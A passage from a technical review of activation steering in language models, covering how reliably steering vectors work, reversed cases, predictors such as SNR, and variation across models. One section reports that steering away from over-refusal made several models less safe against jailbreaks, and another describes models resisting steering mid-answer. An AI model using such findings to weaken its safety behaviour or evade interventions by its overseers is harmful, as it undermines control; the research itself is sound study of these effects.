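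Vu and Nguyen rotate activations to change their direction without changing their length. They argue that direction matters more than length because many current models rescale each activation before every attention and MLP step. By that argument, however, adding a vector gives the next step the same input as rotating the activation to the same direction.

Steering that lengthens an activation in the residual stream makes later layers' contributions relatively smaller. If the activation's length grows from 10 to 51, for example, a later contribution of length 1 falls from 10% of that length to about 2%. Rotating the activation avoids this because it preserves length, but the new direction may still be harmful.

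Vu and Nguyen report little loss of general ability, but their benchmarks of 100 questions each are too small to detect a loss of a few points. In SteerScope, a different rotation method, Spherical Steering, had few side effects in the larger model but also hardly made it express the concept. In the smaller model, it reduced fluency by 0.23, compared with 0.26 for the difference of means, and produced about a quarter of the gain in concept expression, so keeping the activation's length constant does not by itself prevent a loss of fluency.

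In SteerScope, learned methods generally had a better trade-off between expressing the concept and staying relevant than methods computed from averages. In the larger model, for example, A-PSR expressed the concept three times as much as the difference of means did and lost about half as much relevance. But A-PSR needs more training examples, and like any trained vector, it gives weaker evidence about how the model uses the information it encodes.

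Braun and colleagues got the best balance between control and quality by combining a prompt with moderate steering. In Gemma 3 12B, the combination shifted sentiment by about 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 at a steering strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of 1.5 for the same shift. At a given strength, the combination did more damage than steering alone, so its benefit comes from needing less strength.

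### A minimum set of measurements

To claim that steering selectively changed how a model uses encoded information, a study needs at least the following measurements, taken on examples not used to build the vector or choose its strength.

| Measurement | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers in every class, with the AUROC of the model's own score before and after steering | The model only becomes readier to give one answer |
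| Share of replies that are invalid, repetitive or unfinished, counted as failures | The score leaves out the damage |
| Effect and side effects at several strengths and with both signs | One favourable setting, or disruption in either direction |
| At least one ability that played no part in choosing the settings | Damage outside the protected tests |
| Inputs that resemble the target but need the opposite answer | The vector affects a broader behaviour than intended |
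| A prompt, a lower threshold and control vectors with equal side effects | Something simpler works as well, or any push does |

In the triage case, if steering raised both the number of hazards flagged and the AUROC of the model's own hazard score, while false alarms and unrelated abilities stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the model was making better use of what it encodes. If the AUROC stayed the same and false alarms rose along with the hazards flagged, lowering the model's threshold for flagging hazards would probably have worked just as well.

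## How steering varies across examples, behaviours and models

Premise 6 requires steering to work across inputs, not only on average. In the table below, two vectors each raise the score of the intended answer, relative to the alternative, by an average of 1 over ten questions.

| Vector | Effect on each question | Average | Standard deviation | Questions moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
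| Steady | +1 on all ten | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Erratic | +3 on six, −2 on four | 1 | 2.4 | 4 |

If steering effects follow a bell curve, the share of cases that move the wrong way depends only on the average effect divided by the standard deviation. If that ratio is 1, 16% of cases move the wrong way. If it is 0.43, a third do, which is roughly the share in the Llama 2 experiments by Braun and colleagues. The standard deviation in their data is therefore probably more than twice the average effect.

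The count of reversed cases includes drops too small to change the model's answer. But a vector that moved answers up and down at random would reverse about half of them, so a reversed share near 50% shows no more control than chance. To support a claim of reliable steering, a study needs to report the share of cases that move each way and the spread of the effects. It also needs to show that these results hold for new prompts and, if the claim is about a method, for other models.

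### The first large count of reversed cases

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied CAA to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they subtracted the other answer's score from the intended answer's score at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a line to the results and called its slope "steerability". A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

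In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. The slopes for some behaviours formed two clusters, as they would if a vector pushed toward an answer letter as well as toward the behaviour. Suppose a vector raises the score of the intended answer by 0.5 and the score of "A" by 2. The intended answer then gains 2.5 relative to the other answer when it is A and loses 1.5 when it is B. If the intended answer is A on half of the questions, the average gain is 0.5, even though steering works against the intended answer on the other half.

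Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the intended answer when they built the vectors, which should have cancelled any push toward a letter. The effects of steering still depended on which letter stood for the intended answer, or on whether that answer was "Yes" or "No". The favoured letter differed between datasets. Steering toward B was easier on corrigibility questions, and steering toward A was easier on questions about self-awareness. These two factors explained much of the variation between questions on some datasets but left most of it unexplained on others.

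### Agreement among the training pairs

Some behaviours can be steered much more reliably than others. Across the 36 behaviours that Braun and colleagues tested, the share of cases where steering had the reverse of its intended effect ranged from 3% to 50%. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiments, reports average effects between 2.12 and 3.15 for the six most steerable datasets, yet 9.5–22.5% of their cases were reversed. For the six least steerable datasets, about half of the cases were reversed, and the average effect was negative with some prompt formats.

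Braun looked for an explanation in the activations used to build each vector. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two activations in training pair i, and let s be the average of these differences, which is the steering vector. The first measure, directional agreement, is the average cosine between each difference and the vector:

agreement = average over pairs of (dᵢ·s) / (|dᵢ| |s|)

The other measure is how well the positive and negative activations separate along s:

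d′ = (m₊ − m₋) / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's components along s. This is d′ from signal detection theory, applied to activations instead of answers. Datasets with higher agreement or higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer reversed cases.

The lengths of the vectors indicate roughly how much the pair differences agreed in direction. On average, the differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. The steering vector's length equals the average component of the differences along it, so these ratios imply that the average cosine between the differences and the steering vector was roughly 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable.

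The correlation may be at least partly due to vector length. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel and leave a shorter steering vector. Braun added the vectors without rescaling them, so behaviours with more consistent differences were also steered more strongly, which could raise the average effect by itself. The share of reversed cases is better evidence, because lengthening a vector makes a small effect bigger without changing its sign.

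Artificially raising the agreement between the differences doesn't seem to improve steering. When Braun added instructions to the training prompts, such as a request to accept changes to one's goals, the differences agreed much more closely. With instructions and no answer letter in the prompt, vectors from 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full-set vector for most datasets, while the standard format needed about 150 pairs. But no prompt format steered clearly better than the others. The likely reason is that the instructions add the same contrast to every pair, so the differences agree whether or not they capture the behaviour.

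Braun also found that linear classifiers separated the two groups completely even in less steerable datasets. This is weak evidence that the model encodes those behaviours, because the classifiers were tested on the same 1,000 activations they were trained on, and a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling of 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions.

### Separation in six models

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar measures on 38 datasets in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

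SNR = |s|² / (total variance of positive activations + total variance of negative activations)

At many layers, they computed the vector and the measures from half of each dataset and steerability from the other half. Across all combinations, SNR had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability.

| Measure | Correlation with steerability, controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer | Rank correlation with recovery of the true feature in simulations |
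|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Directional agreement | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Manifold capacity (how easily the groups separate in few dimensions) | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Intrinsic dimension of the pair differences | 0.33 | 0.07 | −0.42 |

Controlling for dataset removes each dataset's average, so the remaining correlation mostly shows how well SNR predicts the best layer for a given behaviour. Controlling for layer shows how well it predicts which behaviours steer best at a given layer. SNR does well on both, with a rank correlation of 0.56 when controlling for dataset and 0.72 when controlling for layer.

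Neither control accounts for the length of the vector. Doubling s quadruples the numerator of SNR and, for small pushes, also doubles the steerability slope, so vector length alone produces part of the correlation. Length doesn't fully explain it, since on 26 persona datasets the full ratio predicted steerability better than its numerator or denominator alone in five of the six models. Measuring steerability with all vectors rescaled to the same length would show how much of the correlation remains.

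The simulations test why separation might matter. Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a true feature v₀ and many noise features:

x = αv₀ + β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + …

The coefficient α was higher on average in positive examples than in negative ones, while the noise coefficients had the same distribution in both. The steering vector was the difference of means from 400 pairs. SNR closely tracked the cosine between this vector and the true feature, v₀, but was only weakly related to the number of active noise features (−0.33) and unrelated to how much they overlapped (−0.01). The paper concludes that steering works where the vector recovers the true feature.

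The simulation contains no language model, so it supports only part of that conclusion. Its noise also doesn't depend on the label, so it averages out with enough pairs. In a real dataset, however, an instruction or an answer letter can change along with the label. That would raise SNR while moving the vector away from the behaviour. Braun's vectors hardly changed after 150 pairs on most datasets, which suggests that random noise isn't the main reason steering fails in Llama 2.

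### Where the activations come from

Steering towards the same target can also work well or badly depending on the text and tokens that supply the activations. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only these choices for 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, writing with emojis or refusing. A response counted as a success if a judge model classified it as readable and as showing the target. The table gives the success rate in per cent, averaged over several ways of computing the vector.

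| Text that supplied the activations | Tokens used | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | Last | 33.6 | 50.6 | 58.6 | 47.6 |
| Instruction and question | All | 16.4 | 40.0 | 43.5 | 33.3 |
| Instruction, question and answer | Last | 6.0 | 21.0 | 47.3 | 24.8 |
| Instruction, question and answer | All | 23.1 | 52.7 | 52.1 | 42.6 |
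| Answer only | Last | 7.8 | 24.1 | 33.0 | 21.6 |
| Answer only | All | 11.9 | 19.3 | 28.1 | 19.8 |

Activations from an answer full of emojis made a worse vector than activations from just before the model would write an emoji. Ye and colleagues improved the vectors further by subtracting activations from the same question without the instruction and examples. For vectors based on averages, subtracting these instead of activations from ordinary negative examples raised success from 60% to 86% in Gemma, from 35% to 55% in Llama and from 58% to 73% in Qwen.

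Each score is the best from a search over layers and strengths, so it overstates what one fixed setting would achieve. When the researchers chose the settings on separate questions, activations from the end of the prompt still worked better than those from answers alone. Braun's comparison showed no such advantage for activations recorded before the answer, but it used multiple-choice questions and one fixed layer, so the two results may not conflict. Gao and colleagues found that activations just before an answer also contain the letter the model is about to write, so a more effective source isn't necessarily closer to the concept.

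### Differences between models

Tan and colleagues found that the same behaviours tended to steer well in both of their models. The rank correlation between the models was 0.769 with the original prompts and 0.586 with changed ones, and they concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the behaviours, so even a perfect one would allow steering to work much better in one model than in another.

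Evidence from more models is less encouraging. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested two related methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Both methods are meant to make a model perform a task, such as giving a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. One method adds a function vector, which is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, to the model's activation. The other replaces the model's activation with a task vector, which is an activation from a prompt with examples.

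The benchmark was the same model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of model-task combinations that reached each share of that accuracy.

| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, tuned | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47 | 76 | 69 |
| At least 75% | 37 | 68 | 54 |
| At least 90% | 20 | 52 | 35 |
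| 100% | 12 | 28 | 16 |

These figures are generous because Da Silva and colleagues used the best layer for every combination. Models also needed very different settings. On the capitals task in Mistral 7B v0.3, the function vector had no useful effect until it included 128 attention heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the total. Chat training made function vectors work better on average and task vectors work worse. The researchers found no clear architectural pattern that explained the failures.

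They didn't test CAA, so their results don't directly contradict Tan and colleagues'. But the results do make it risky to generalise from two models, and most of the evidence on reversed cases comes from one or two models.

### New prompts and jailbreaks

A vector that works on ordinary prompts usually keeps working when the instructions change. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, then measured steerability again with the same vector. The rank correlation with the original steerability was 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen, though steering was weaker on average, especially in Qwen. Vectors tended to transfer less well when the added instructions changed the unsteered model's behaviour more (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.46). This is a problem because people often want to steer a model toward something it doesn't normally do.

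The intended effect of steering can transfer while a related behaviour fails. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They included refusals of harmful requests in the training examples so that the vector would preserve those refusals. They then tested harmful requests with and without a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safety training). The table shows results before and after steering with the difference of means.

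| Model | Harmless requests answered (%) | Safe on harmful requests (%) | Safe on harmful requests with a jailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

The models also answered 15 to 34 points more of the requests in a second benchmark of harmless requests, so a test that measured only the intended effect would have shown clear transfer. But safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of five steering methods and four models. In Qwen, harmful requests with a jailbreak had activations close to those of harmless requests, which may be why steering toward answering affected both. Goyal and Daumé found a similar pattern when they steered models to rely on a supplied text. The models used relevant text more, but irrelevant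 text also misled them more often.

### Recovery in the middle of an answer

The effect of steering can also change within a single answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used features from sparse autoencoders to steer five models toward topics unrelated to the question. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while a vector steered it toward body positions. It wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and began a much better explanation while the vector was still active.

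Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and the restart improved the answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved their answers this way less than 1% of the time. None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart.

To find out what triggers the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues gave the model the beginning of an off-topic answer to continue. Without steering, the model restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, and nearly all of those restarts succeeded. With steering, it restarted in 2–3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. Off-topic text alone therefore seems enough to prompt a restart, and steering makes recovery harder.

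Under the same steering, text after a natural restart improved 2.1 times as much as text after an on-topic passage of the same length, so the model's most recent words being on topic may not fully explain why it stays on topic after a restart. Setting 26 autoencoder features to zero lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing random features did not lower it, so those 26 features contribute to the restarts but don't account for most of them.

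Recovery of this kind, as McKenzie and colleagues counted it, is too rare to explain most failures of steering. They counted only restarts that the model put into words, so they would have missed a model that returned to the topic without saying so. Recovery also can't explain the reversed multiple-choice cases, because those tests score a single answer token. The experiments don't show whether a model would undo steering that corrected its mistakes. Instructing the model to get back on track if it went off-topic raised the restart rate to 31.7%, so a user's prompt could interfere with a steering vector that someone else had added.

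### Can one predict the failures and avoid them?

If separation predicts steerability, one could measure separation first and steer only the behaviours that score well. A correlation of 0.76 means that SNR accounts for about 58% of the variance in steerability across combinations of dataset and layer, which is enough to help choose between layers or discard the least promising behaviours.

SNR, directional agreement, d′ and the logit lens accuracy that Billa uses each give one number for a whole dataset, so they don't identify the individual cases that will go wrong. Even the most steerable datasets had 9.5–22.5% reversed cases. The measures are also computed from the examples used to build the vector, so they contain no information about a jailbreak or an instruction that those examples lack.

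Braun tested steering on questions not used to compute the measures, as did Bhattarai and Alhanai. But their correlations describe all the behaviours together. A stricter test would be to choose a cutoff using some behaviours, apply it to others, and report how many of the accepted vectors worked and how many reversed cases they produced.

A predictor would also have to work better than testing the vector on labelled questions. If 20 of 100 questions move the wrong way, the 95% interval for the true share is roughly 12–28%, which is more useful than an estimate based on a correlation. Anyone who builds a vector from labelled pairs can set some aside for this test. Measures such as SNR are mainly useful for narrowing down many layers and behaviours beforehand.

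If a vector is meant to push every input the same way, one can find the individual inputs on which it has the opposite effect by running the model with and without steering. In the triage case, if adding the hazard vector lowered the model's probability of flagging a message, one could keep the unsteered answer. But this check would miss false alarms, because the vector is meant to raise that probability, even when the message is harmless.
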